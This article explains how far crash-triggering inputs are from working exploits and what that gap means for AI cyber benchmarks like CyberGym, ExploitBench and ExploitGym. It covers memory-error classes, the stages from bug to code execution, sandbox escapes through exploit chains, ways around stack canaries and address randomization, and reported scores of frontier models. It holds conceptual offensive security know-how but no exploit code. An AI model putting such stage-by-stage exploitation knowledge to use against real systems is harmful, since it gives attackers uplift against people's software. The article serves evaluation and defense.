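# From Crash-Triggering Inputs to Working Exploits: How Large the Gap Is and What It Means for AI Cyber Scores

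## What lies between a crash and a usable exploit

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to give an attacker an ability the software's makers meant to deny, most often the ability to run the attacker's own code on someone else's machine. Many exploits start from a memory error, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Testers often notice these errors because the program crashes, but many bugs that can crash a program never give an attacker control of it.

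Many tests of AI hacking ability, including CyberGym, count a success once a model produces an input that crashes a vulnerable program or sets off an error detector. The input's value to an attacker depends on how much work remains to turn it into a working exploit.

### Memory errors

C and C++, the languages behind most browsers and operating systems, leave memory management largely to the programmer. A program allocates a block of memory, stores the block's address in a pointer, and frees the block when it is no longer needed. The language does not check that the pointer still leads where it should. Major browser and operating-system vendors attribute 65–70% of the vulnerabilities reported in recent years to memory errors, according to *MallocSan* (2026), a paper on a tool that detects these errors in closed-source programs. A vulnerability here means a bug that an attacker could use to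 get past a security boundary.

*SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018), a survey of detection tools, defines a program as memory-safe if its pointers access only the objects they came from, and only while those objects are valid. An overflow is a spatial violation, in which the program reads or writes past the edge of a block of memory into whatever lies next to it. A use after free is a temporal violation, in which the program frees a block but later follows the old pointer to it. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly something the attacker put there. In a type confusion, the program treats an object of one kind as another, so it may use a plain number as an address.

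Any of these errors can occur without causing a crash. *IdSan* (2020), a paper on another detection tool, explains that an overflow may only overwrite neighbouring variables, and nothing looks wrong until the program uses them. Testers need to remove that delay, which an attacker can take advantage of.

### Fuzzers, sanitizers and their reports

A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs and records those that crash it, along with a stack trace, the list of functions the program was running at the time. Testers usually connect the fuzzer to its target through a harness, a small program that passes test inputs directly to one part of a larger codebase. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this work, notes that a good harness also sets the target up properly and cleans up after each run, so that results are repeatable and fuzzing stays fast. Because the harness calls that part of the code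 directly, a crash does not prove that an attacker could get the same bytes to the same function in the finished product.

A sanitizer is checking code built into a test version of a program. It stops the program at a memory error and prints a report. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, tracks which bytes the program may access and places off-limits areas called red zones around each block of memory. It therefore catches many bad accesses that would not have crashed the ordinary program, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) points out. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, the tool typically doubles a program's running time and should not be included in released programs.

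An AddressSanitizer report opens with a class of error, such as "heap-buffer-overflow" (the heap is the pool from which a program takes blocks of memory as it runs). It then gives the address, the size of the access, whether it was a read or a write, and the stack trace. It also shows where the address lies relative to a nearby block and traces the code that allocated the block and, after a use after free, the code that freed it. The program then exits, by LLVM's design, because the first corruption leaves it in an inconsistent state and further reports could mislead. This suits a developer who wants to fix the first error, but the report doesn't show what the program would have done next, which is what an attacker wants to know.

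Fuzzers and sanitizers together have produced crashes in large numbers. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that runs them on open-source software, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, say the service has a near-zero false-positive rate. A true positive here is a real bug, but not necessarily one an attacker can exploit. Song and colleagues note that sanitizers deliberately report even errors that turn out to be harmless, because it isn't known whether an error is exploitable when the tool finds it.

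### From the bug to control

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, a test of AI models on the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, divide the way from a bug to control of a program into five stages:

1. Reach the faulty code. The attacker finds an input that makes the program run the lines containing the bug. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
2. Trigger the error. The input makes the program violate memory safety or crash. With no control gained, this is a crash input. Many sources call it a "proof of concept" or "proof of vulnerability", names that suggest rather more.
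3. Gain a primitive inside the target. A primitive is a repeatable ability gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place. Early primitives may work only within limits: in Chrome's JavaScript engine they reach only a fenced-off region of memory.
4. Gain general memory access. The attacker can now read and write across the whole process (the running program and its memory) and can learn where its code and data lie.
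5. Take control. The attacker redirects the program and runs code of their own choosing.

Someone who completes these steps even once, in a test setting, has a working exploit, which is a program or input that uses a bug to do something forbidden, usually to run the attacker's code. Some bugs let the attacker skip steps. Song and colleagues give the example of a record that stores a user's name next to a flag showing whether the user is an administrator. A name that is too long overwrites the flag and raises the user's privileges, so the attacker doesn't need general access to memory or any code of their own.

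Defenders treat the stages differently. According to Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, a team that receives a crash input typically files a security issue and asks for a fix, but not at high priority. General memory access usually convinces defenders that the bug is serious, and a demonstration of full control typically leads them to recommend patching at once. Bugcrowd adds that people usually need years of specialized training and practice to get from a crash to full control. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security training environments for AI models, but its order of urgency is sensible.

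### What an attack still needs

A working exploit may succeed only once, on the researcher's own machine, whereas a weaponized exploit succeeds reliably against deployed systems with their defenses on, and an attacker can use it in a real attack.

Making an exploit reliable can itself take a lot of work. Evans (2015), writing for Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, asks whether an exploit ever crashes its target, whether it works across different patch levels and alongside security software, and whether the program stays stable afterwards. Evans reserves "100% reliable" for exploits that are sure to succeed against a specific version and environment, and that can at least detect problems and abort quietly. Overflows from one heap block into another seldom meet that standard, because the attacker must first arrange the heap favourably, and this usually involves some chance.

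Fuzzers are designed to trigger crashes, but for an attacker a crash may be the worst outcome. The Chrome security team at Google (2024) observes that crashes can give an attack away and that the attacker may get only one try. Not every attacker needs near-perfect reliability, though. A criminal who sends an attack to very many people can accept a low success rate, while a spy with a single target has less room for failure.

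The exploit must also reach its victim. Google's baseline is a person who visits a web page and clicks on links. If the attack needs the user to do anything more, fewer attempts succeed and the user has more time to become suspicious. A bug that appears only on unusual hardware is useful only if the targets own that hardware. It also matters which updates the victim has installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet available, and an n-day is one whose fix is public but not installed everywhere. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a recent fix and use the bug until people update. Evans describes a similar case in Adobe Flash, where exploits for a bug appeared in criminals' ready-made attack kits after Adobe released the patch but well before Project Zero published any details. The bug then counted as exploited in the wild, meaning it was known to have been used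 in a real attack.

Then there are mitigations, defenses that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Four kinds come up again and again.

Address randomization puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time the program starts, or, for an operating system's kernel, each time the machine boots. An attacker who can redirect the program's execution therefore doesn't know where to send it. A wrong guess may crash the target, and people notice crashes.

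A stack canary protects a function's return address, which is where the program should continue when the function ends. The compiler adds code that places a secret value between the function's local variables and that address, then checks the value before the function returns. This stops an attacker from using a continuous overflow to take over the return address, but Evans describes a bug in an image decoder whose stray write skipped over the canary.

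Both defenses depend on secrets. *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (Cook, 2017) calls them probabilistic protections, in contrast to deterministic ones such as read-only memory, which a leaked secret cannot disable. If a second bug reveals the canary, the attacker can write the correct value back during the overflow, and a leaked address can make the memory layout predictable again. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* concludes that randomization makes information leaks more valuable.

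A sandbox runs risky code, such as the part of a browser that handles web pages, in a process with very few rights. An attacker who takes control of that process still can't reach the user's files, passwords or other programs. Escaping the sandbox usually takes another bug, so Google describes successful browser exploits as chains: an error in the JavaScript engine, an escape from the engine's own isolated memory, control of the web-page process, and an escape from the browser's sandbox. An input that triggers a crash is, at best, the start of one of these steps.

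Memory tagging gives each block of memory a label and puts a matching label in the pointers that may use it. The processor compares the two, which makes a pointer much less useful to an attacker if it reaches into a neighbouring block or is used after its own block has been freed. A reader comment under Schneier on Security's *Apple’s New Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes this as a way to "password protect every memory allocation in hardware". CyberScoop reported that Apple expects its version to make exploit chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". In this assessment of its own product, Apple does not claim that exploitation becomes impossible.

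### Two similar reports

AddressSanitizer uses the label "heap-buffer-overflow" both for a bug that reads one byte past the end of a heap block and for one that lets an attacker write eight bytes of their choosing somewhat further along. The two reports have the same layout and differ in a few details, mainly the word "READ" or "WRITE" and the number of bytes.

The two bugs differ greatly in their use to an attacker. The over-read exposes at most one byte of neighbouring data, and often exposes nothing, because the program may never send that byte anywhere the attacker can see it. The write can change a neighbouring object, such as the field that records a list's length. If the program then uses the false length, the attacker may be able to read and write far beyond the list, which is already a primitive. Larger over-reads can be more useful. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was an over-read that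 let outsiders read long stretches of servers' memory, and a leak of that size could also reveal the secrets that address randomization and canaries depend on.

AddressSanitizer's developers were aware of the problem and added an optional "scariness" score. In LLVM's tests for this feature, a one-byte read just past a heap block scores 12, and an eight-byte write well outside one scores 52. The score adds up features of the access, such as its size and the type of memory involved. In a comment in *asan_scariness_score.h*, the LLVM file that computes the score, the developers warn readers not to "expect any deep science here". The score does not account for whether an attacker can choose the value written or decide where it lands. A benchmark that only checks whether the sanitizer printed a report would give the one-byte read and the eight-byte write the same credit.

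### Overstating and understating

Such a benchmark yields a sanitizer-based score, which counts an attempt as a success when its input triggers a sanitizer report or a crash. Policymakers and AI developers care instead about offensive uplift, meaning how much more attackers can do, or how much more cheaply they can do it, with an AI system than without one. Sanitizer-based scores could overstate or understate that uplift.

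Crash-based scores would overstate a model's offensive ability if models that produce many crash inputs seldom got any further, or if their exploits failed against real defenses. One useful measure is the conversion rate, the share of bugs shown by a crash that a study turned into working exploits. If the rate is low, a high score mostly reflects bugs that attackers could not use, or could use only after people had done the difficult part themselves.

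Crash-based scores would understate a model's ability if it could do much more than the test requires, because they don't distinguish a model that can get no further than a crash from one that would go on to take control. They also leave out bugs that the detector misses. Sanitizers that rely on red zones, for example, miss overflows from one field to another inside a single object, as Song and colleagues explain, and Evans counts these overflows among the bugs best suited to fully reliable exploits. The scores also exclude any help a model gives with the rest of an attack, such as reaching the victim or adapting an exploit to another version of the software. The same benchmark can overstate a weak model's ability while understating a strong one's.

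## What sanitizer-based scores count

The makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all quoted CyberGym scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the media software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. When it was published, it was more than seven times the size of any earlier cybersecurity benchmark. The vulnerabilities all come from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, so a fuzzer and a sanitizer had already found each one, and the developers had fixed it.

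### One CyberGym task

Each task uses the version of the program just before the fix. The agent, a language model that can run commands and read their output, receives the source code, a runnable copy of the program and a short description of the bug. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on their fixes. A description is typically about 24 words long and gives the bug's approximate location, type and cause. The agent has to use it to find the bug in a codebase that typically has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. It then builds an input, submits it, reads the program's response and tries again. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps per task in their runs.

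The grader runs the input on two sanitizer-enabled builds of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. To pass, the input must crash the first build but not the second. An input that crashes both either triggers a different bug or shows that the fix was incomplete, and it doesn't count. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes.

In one success that the paper describes in detail, GPT-4.1 found a faulty function in an image-processing program and altered a sample image until AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a heap block. GPT-4.1 received full credit for triggering this error.

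CyberGym tests the first two of the five stages from bug to control that Lee and Brumley set out. It gives the agent a description of the bug, which removes much of the searching. Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the bugs. Two easier settings give the agent more information. The first adds the stack trace of a known crash, and the second also adds the patch, which simulates work on an n-day.

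Reproducing a bug from a short description still takes skill. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, and that fuzzers needed a median of 324 days to expose vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. The first agents did badly on programs that expect long, structured inputs. About two-thirds of all tasks have a known crash input longer than 100 bytes, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 passed only around 10% of those.

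### From 18% to 97%

In the original runs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest at 17.9%, and all eleven models together solved 27.2% of the tasks. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 then scored 22.0% when it could reason at length and 7.7% with minimal reasoning, and scores rose quickly after that.

The later figures come from model developers and security vendors, who choose their own agents and budgets. Tech Jack Solutions, which has collected published scores, warns against treating full runs and runs on the 300-task sample as the same measurement. Some figures have also changed after publication. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a revised 74% for Claude Opus 4.6. CyberMaterial reported summer 2026 results for OpenAI's security model GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026) reported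 a security vendor's results for the same period.

| Released or reported | Model or system | CyberGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning (300 tasks) | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | Tech Jack Solutions |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Tech Jack Solutions |
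| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated version | 85.6% | CyberMaterial |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR agent system | 97% | Gibson |

The last result was nearly four percentage points above the previous leader's, so at least one other entrant had already scored above 90%. The rise in scores may not be due entirely to better hacking skill. OpenAI described its June update as both more permissive and more capable, and a model that refuses fewer tasks will pass more of them.

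By June 2026 Epoch AI considered the test essentially saturated, meaning that scores were close to the highest realistically possible. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the bug, so it treated 95% as the ceiling. Even that seemed high to Epoch, because the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described bug counts. According to Anthropic, frontier models crash the program on more than 95% of tasks if any crash counts, so many of the remaining failures were crashes from the wrong bug. TrendAI's 97% is above Epoch's ceiling, which suggests that either the ceiling was slightly low or some attempts found the right bug despite a poor description.

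Models may also score highly because they memorized the bugs and their fixes, which are public. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference. But the newest bug in the set dates from April 2025, and the training data of models released in 2026 probably runs past that date, so nobody can repeat the comparison for the models with the highest scores.

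### Other tests that stop at a crash

How closely a crash on such a test resembles a flaw in the finished product depends partly on where the input enters the program and how the tester built it. CyberGym's tests are relatively artificial in both respects because they use OSS-Fuzz's harnesses and programs compiled with sanitizers.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a similar approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems that find and patch bugs in open-source software. The systems sent inputs through fuzzing harnesses, and sanitizers detected whether an input had triggered a bug. FuzzingBrain-Bench also counts crashes, and SEC-bench, a smaller set of 200 vulnerabilities from 29 projects, relies on sanitizer reports.

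The later SEC-bench Pro has a more realistic entry point. It covers 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the agent has to discover them. These engines normally take scripts as input, and any web page can supply one, so the agent's input has much the same form as an attacker's.

The grader runs that input on a vulnerable build, a patched build and the latest version, then tries to identify which source files caused the crash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public grader was too inaccurate at identifying these files, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added a second agent that checks whether repairing the suspected files makes the input harmless. Even when crash detection is reliable, it can be hard to tell which bug caused a crash.

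Patch-to-PoC tests models on bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A crash input can be a small program that makes system calls, the requests ordinary programs use to reach the kernel, so no harness is needed. Lee and Brumley report that the models triggered crashes for 56% of the bugs, and note that another language model judged the results. They distrust such judges for the finer stages of exploitation, where a model's output can easily include claims of abilities it hasn't shown.

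ExploitBench has both ordinary release builds and AddressSanitizer builds for each bug, and it records sanitizer reports and plain crashes as separate results. Its results therefore distinguish bugs that only a sanitizer detects from bugs that crash the program people actually run.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the CyberGym team's follow-up, extends the test to defense. It covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects, and agents must discover the bug, produce a crash input and write a patch. An agent can complete all three tasks without building an exploit.

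### What a sanitizer gets right

Language models can write convincing reports of bugs that don't exist, and a maintainer may lose hours on each one. A sanitizer report is much less likely to be wrong, because it records a faulty memory access that the program actually made. Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

CyberGym also produced this kind of evidence. In the original runs, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the patched program as well as the unpatched one. Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions of the software, and 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates by hand, they had nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. The inputs also exposed 18 incomplete patches.

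The researchers then let agents search 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct zero-days. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which they confirmed seven. Several inputs can trigger the same bug, so even a count of genuine crashes may be much higher than the number of vulnerabilities that caused them.

Because GPT-5 also did better on the benchmark, Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity abilities. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a comparison of two models. The comparison is some evidence that the score tracks skill at finding bugs, but neither experiment required an exploit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their plans for future work, where they say that a test of exploitation would need finer-grained ways of detecting what an agent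 had achieved.

### Real bugs and exploitable bugs

Whether a confirmed bug is exploitable depends on what an attacker could make the released program do with it.

CyberGym covers 28 types of sanitizer crash. One of the common types is the null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing. This is a real bug that developers should fix, but on a modern system it usually just stops the program. A crash can matter if the program is a server that others rely on, though it seldom gives anyone control of the machine.

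More promising errors may not lead to an exploit either. The finished product may reject the input before it reaches the faulty function, or the release build may have unused space where the sanitizer put a red zone, so the stray write does no damage.

The ExploitGym test gives models 898 real vulnerabilities and asks them to use each one to run their own code. Its creators told Epoch AI that roughly 60–70% of the bugs allow this in the default setting, where the standard mitigations are off. If they are right, about a third of the bugs are real but can't be used to run the model's code, however good the model is. That share would presumably be larger with mitigations on.

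The remaining bugs can still be useful to an attacker, because a bug that can't be exploited alone may supply a step needed to exploit another. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tried Claude Mythos Preview on their own code, found that it could combine several low-severity bugs into one high-severity exploit.

### The gap that saturated tests hid

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. CyberGym scores seemed to support the sceptics, with Mythos Preview at 83.1% and the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security-focused version of OpenAI's model, at 81.8%.

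Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but Epoch judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits.

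Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests that require more than a crash, such as ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview used 18 of 41 bugs to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 did so with at most one, a difference that CyberGym could not measure.

Besides saturation, another cause of the confusion was that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. A lead over GPT-5.5 appeared only when others tested the stronger April version.

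Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding bugs. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill, although it thought Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test might come closest. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organizations jumped that spring, reaching 262% above their 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget.

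Scores for finding and fixing bugs were still close together months later. In early November 2026, the top nine models were less than six percentage points apart on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests those two tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored slightly higher than the larger Opus 5.5.

The broader index still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. Barry used it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare closed models with those anyone can download. The best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

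### The tests behind risk ratings

AI companies also use cyber tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's evidence in late 2025 came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model might reach "High", the second-highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the protections a model requires based on its dangerous abilities.

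A crash meets neither definition of the top level, "Critical". A model qualifies if, working alone, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in real use and turn them into working exploits, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. GPT-5.6 found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but OpenAI kept it below this level because it could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

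GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the rating, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1. By then OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, because both were saturated. It replaced them with four public benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code. CyberGym was not among them. Only SEC-bench Pro still gave full marks for an input that triggers a bug.

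Much of the case for the rating came from trials on real software, in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra produced working zero-day exploits against a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. Its results were more mixed in tests by the outside firm Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI must judge how many are enough because no benchmark score can determine that.

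On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to find and validate "exploitable vulnerabilities". The model is rated Critical. Astra already held that rating, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), so the evidence gathered for Astra in September supported much of the case for GPT-6 Cyber's rating.

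The new results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Cyber also concern exploits more than crashes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists a score of 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. In a separate exercise on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. A test that required only a crash would have credited it with all 1,724. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same research setup.

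## Theory: why a detector's report does not settle exploitability

GPT-6 Cyber built no working exploit for 776 of the Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced. Some of these may be impossible to exploit, while others may have been too hard for the model. We can't tell which from the crash or the failed attempt.

### Exploits as programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how hackers came to treat an exploit as a program for an unintended machine, which the paper calls a "weird machine". The attacker programs this machine with input data, and its instructions are pieces of the target's own code doing their usual work on corrupted data. For example, if an overflow corrupts a memory allocator's records, the allocator's routine housekeeping may write to an address the attacker chose. Such a write is a primitive, which serves as one instruction of the weird machine.

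Bratus and colleagues regard a finished exploit as a constructive proof. Anyone who runs it sees that the target can do something its makers believed it couldn't.

Thomas Dullien (2017) defined the idea exactly in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Dullien models the program the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for how each input moves the program from one state to the next. The real program imitates this design on a computer whose memory can hold far more patterns than the design needs. Patterns that correspond to a state in the design are intended states. Others occur briefly while the program carries out an intended step, and they always lead back to an intended state whatever the attacker sends. Dullien calls all the rest weird states.

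A program usually enters a weird state because of a bug. Unless something stops it, it keeps running its normal code on memory the code was not written to handle, and each new input has effects the developer never planned. The attacker wants to break a security property, a statement that should always hold for the design, such as "nobody can obtain a stored secret without its password". Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable intended state to start from, moving the program into a weird state, and then steering it with further inputs until a security property fails.

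A crash input only has to reach a weird state, which is where a sanitizer ends the test.

### Two designs and one flipped bit

Dullien compares two versions of a tiny server to show how much exploitability depends on a program's design. Both versions store up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a nonzero 32-bit number. When someone submits a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair.

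The security property is defined as a game. A defender stores a random secret under a random password, and the attacker exchanges messages with the server before and after this. The property holds if an attacker who sends n messages in total has at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining the secret, which is what guessing would achieve.

The first version of the server keeps its pairs in a flat array and searches through them each time. The second, more efficient version uses linked lists, in which each record also holds the address of the next one. Both versions are meant to do exactly the same job.

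Dullien then allows the attacker, once during the game, to pause the server at any moment, flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers, and resume the server. Real attackers can rarely choose the moment so freely, but many real bugs let them change much more than one bit.

The linked-list version is exploitable. A single flipped bit in one of the links makes the server misread its records, and the attacker can then obtain the defender's secret. Dullien proves that the array version is safe, because an ordinary user could get anything the flip gives the attacker by sending at most 10,000 extra messages.

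The array contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien lists five possible effects. Three leave the server in an intended state, and the attacker either could have made the same change through ordinary requests or learns nothing from it. The other two create weird states, such as two entries with the same password, but the attacker could also get everything the server then outputs through ordinary requests. The flip therefore gives the attacker at most the equivalent of 10,000 more guesses at a password with about 4.3 billion possible values, which raises the chance of guessing it by about 1 in 430,000.

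The attacker never redirects the execution of either version, but the linked-list server still leaks the secret. Dullien uses this to argue against relying too much on control-flow integrity, a mitigation that restricts a program to the paths laid down in its code.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only one flipped bit, and an attacker who could flip two might do better. It also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the registers or the program's code, and that the server is secure as long as its memory is intact. The list of five effects is not proved, but Dullien says readers can easily verify it by inspecting the code, which is reasonable for a program of 45 lines.

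Nobody can inspect a browser in the same way. Its developers have no complete specification separating its intended states from the others, and nobody knows how many weird states it can enter or what it might do in them. A proof would have to cover every way into those states and every sequence of inputs that could follow. Real programs also rely heavily on linked structures like the one that failed in Dullien's comparison.

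Dullien's proof is nevertheless more rigorous than most work on weird machines. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) says that informal proof sketches are standard in the field and cites Dullien's treatment as a more formal example to follow.

*Adversarial reachability for program-level security analysis* (2023) provides a framework for checking whether a program is vulnerable or immune to a specified attacker who can do more than craft inputs, such as cause hardware faults. As in Dullien's proof, a verdict of "immune" applies only to the attacker in the model.

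### Violations that lead nowhere

The array server shows that an attacker can corrupt memory and still gain practically nothing. The more bugs like this a crash count includes, the more it overstates offensive ability.

*Antiproof* (2026), a paper on tools that detect vulnerabilities and test whether they are exploitable, also notes that the test harness may have needed high privileges that an attacker wouldn't have. The paper therefore distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows a violation in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which must show what an attacker can do to a deployed system.

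Dullien's later blog post, *Why exploits prefer memory corruption* (2024), gives a reason to expect the opposite. It treats every possible content of a computer's memory as a point, so n bits of memory give 2ⁿ points, and each instruction moves the computer from one point to another. Once a bug puts the program into a weird state, these moves are no longer the ones its developer planned, and they behave rather like random jumps. In a network with enough random connections, most points belong to one giant region in which every point can be reached from every other. An attacker who gets into that region can probably reach a state that serves the attack.

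If that is right, most serious memory corruption is exploitable in principle. But the argument depends on the jumps being random enough, and the post says only that this "probably holds well enough for sufficiently good memory corruption bugs", without explaining how to recognize such bugs. In the array server the jumps are far from random, because its weird states lead only to similar ones or back to normal operation. A null pointer dereference usually gives the attacker no further moves.

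Dullien thinks that, given enough time to prepare, non-exploitability is "the exception, not the rule". This is an informed judgement about complex software, and neither the proof nor the random-jump argument gives the percentage of crashes that are exploitable. Theory therefore shows that a crash count can overstate the number of exploitable bugs, but not by how much.

### Failures that prove little

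A single working exploit is enough to show that a bug is exploitable. Vanegue (2023), in slides for a talk called *Adversarial Logic*, says the defining feature of the problem is that an attacker needs only one path that works. Showing that a bug is not exploitable requires ruling out every possible program for the weird machine, which is very hard when, as Dullien puts it, the bug supplies the language of a computer "that has never been programmed before".

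Experts have repeatedly misjudged such cases. Dullien mentions bugs in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, and random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. In each case, much of the security community was convinced that attackers could not make meaningful use of the memory corruption, until someone did. The examples can't be used to estimate how often confident verdicts are wrong, because Dullien chose them as mistakes and didn't count the verdicts that held up.

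GPT-6 Cyber's 948 exploits are therefore a minimum for the number of exploitable bugs among the 1,724. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of its bugs allow code execution. The upper figure is less certain than the lower one, because a working exploit shows that a bug is exploitable, but ruling out the remaining bugs is mostly a judgement.

A sanitizer report provides even less evidence about exploitability than a serious attempt at an exploit, because it describes only the first violation in a single run. *RootSink* (2026), a paper on reproducible crashes in C and C++, calls the reported access the "sink" and the earlier mistake that made it possible the "root cause". In its example, the sink is a read inside a memory-copying routine, and the root cause is an incomplete check. With a different input, the same check might allow a larger read or even a write. Program-analysis studies have found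 worse effects of this kind behind crashes that looked mild.

So a crash-based score can understate what a model's findings are worth, even when the model has stopped at the crash.

### Flaws that produce no report

Sanitizers also miss whole classes of flaw, and CyberGym leaves these out because it uses only bugs that sanitizers caught. MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialized values, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches integer overflows, and KASAN does AddressSanitizer's work in the Linux kernel, but even combined with AddressSanitizer they leave large gaps.

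Some newer tools also miss overflows from one field to another inside a single object. *PTSan* (2026) reports that its sanitizer, designed to check only whole objects, caught all 150 of a test suite's spatial errors that reached outside an object, but none of the 42 that stayed inside one. A tool that also narrowed the permitted range to individual fields caught 28 of the 42.

Extra space in a memory block can also hide an error. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes such a bug in FreeType, a library that draws text. A debugger showed the program using an out-of-range index, but AddressSanitizer reported nothing because the program had allocated more memory than it needed and the access fell inside the block.

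AddressSanitizer can also miss an access that jumps over its red zones and lands in another object in use. It caught no errors of this type in the *PTSan* tests. These errors matter for exploitability because an attacker who can reach a chosen object is better placed than one who can only overflow into neighbouring bytes. *LiteRSan* (2025), a paper on a sanitizer for Rust programs, describes a similar weakness with freed memory. AddressSanitizer delays the reuse of freed blocks, but once the program reuses one, an old pointer to it looks valid again.

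AddressSanitizer also misses some races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and the result depends on which gets there first. In one Firefox bug, part of the browser could repeatedly overwrite a language setting while another part was reading it. A test ran the relevant code without an AddressSanitizer error, and reviewers recognized the missing coordination only by comparing the source code with the fix. AddressSanitizer can catch the effects of a race if the harmful timing occurs during the test and leads to a forbidden memory access, but testers can't rely on either happening.

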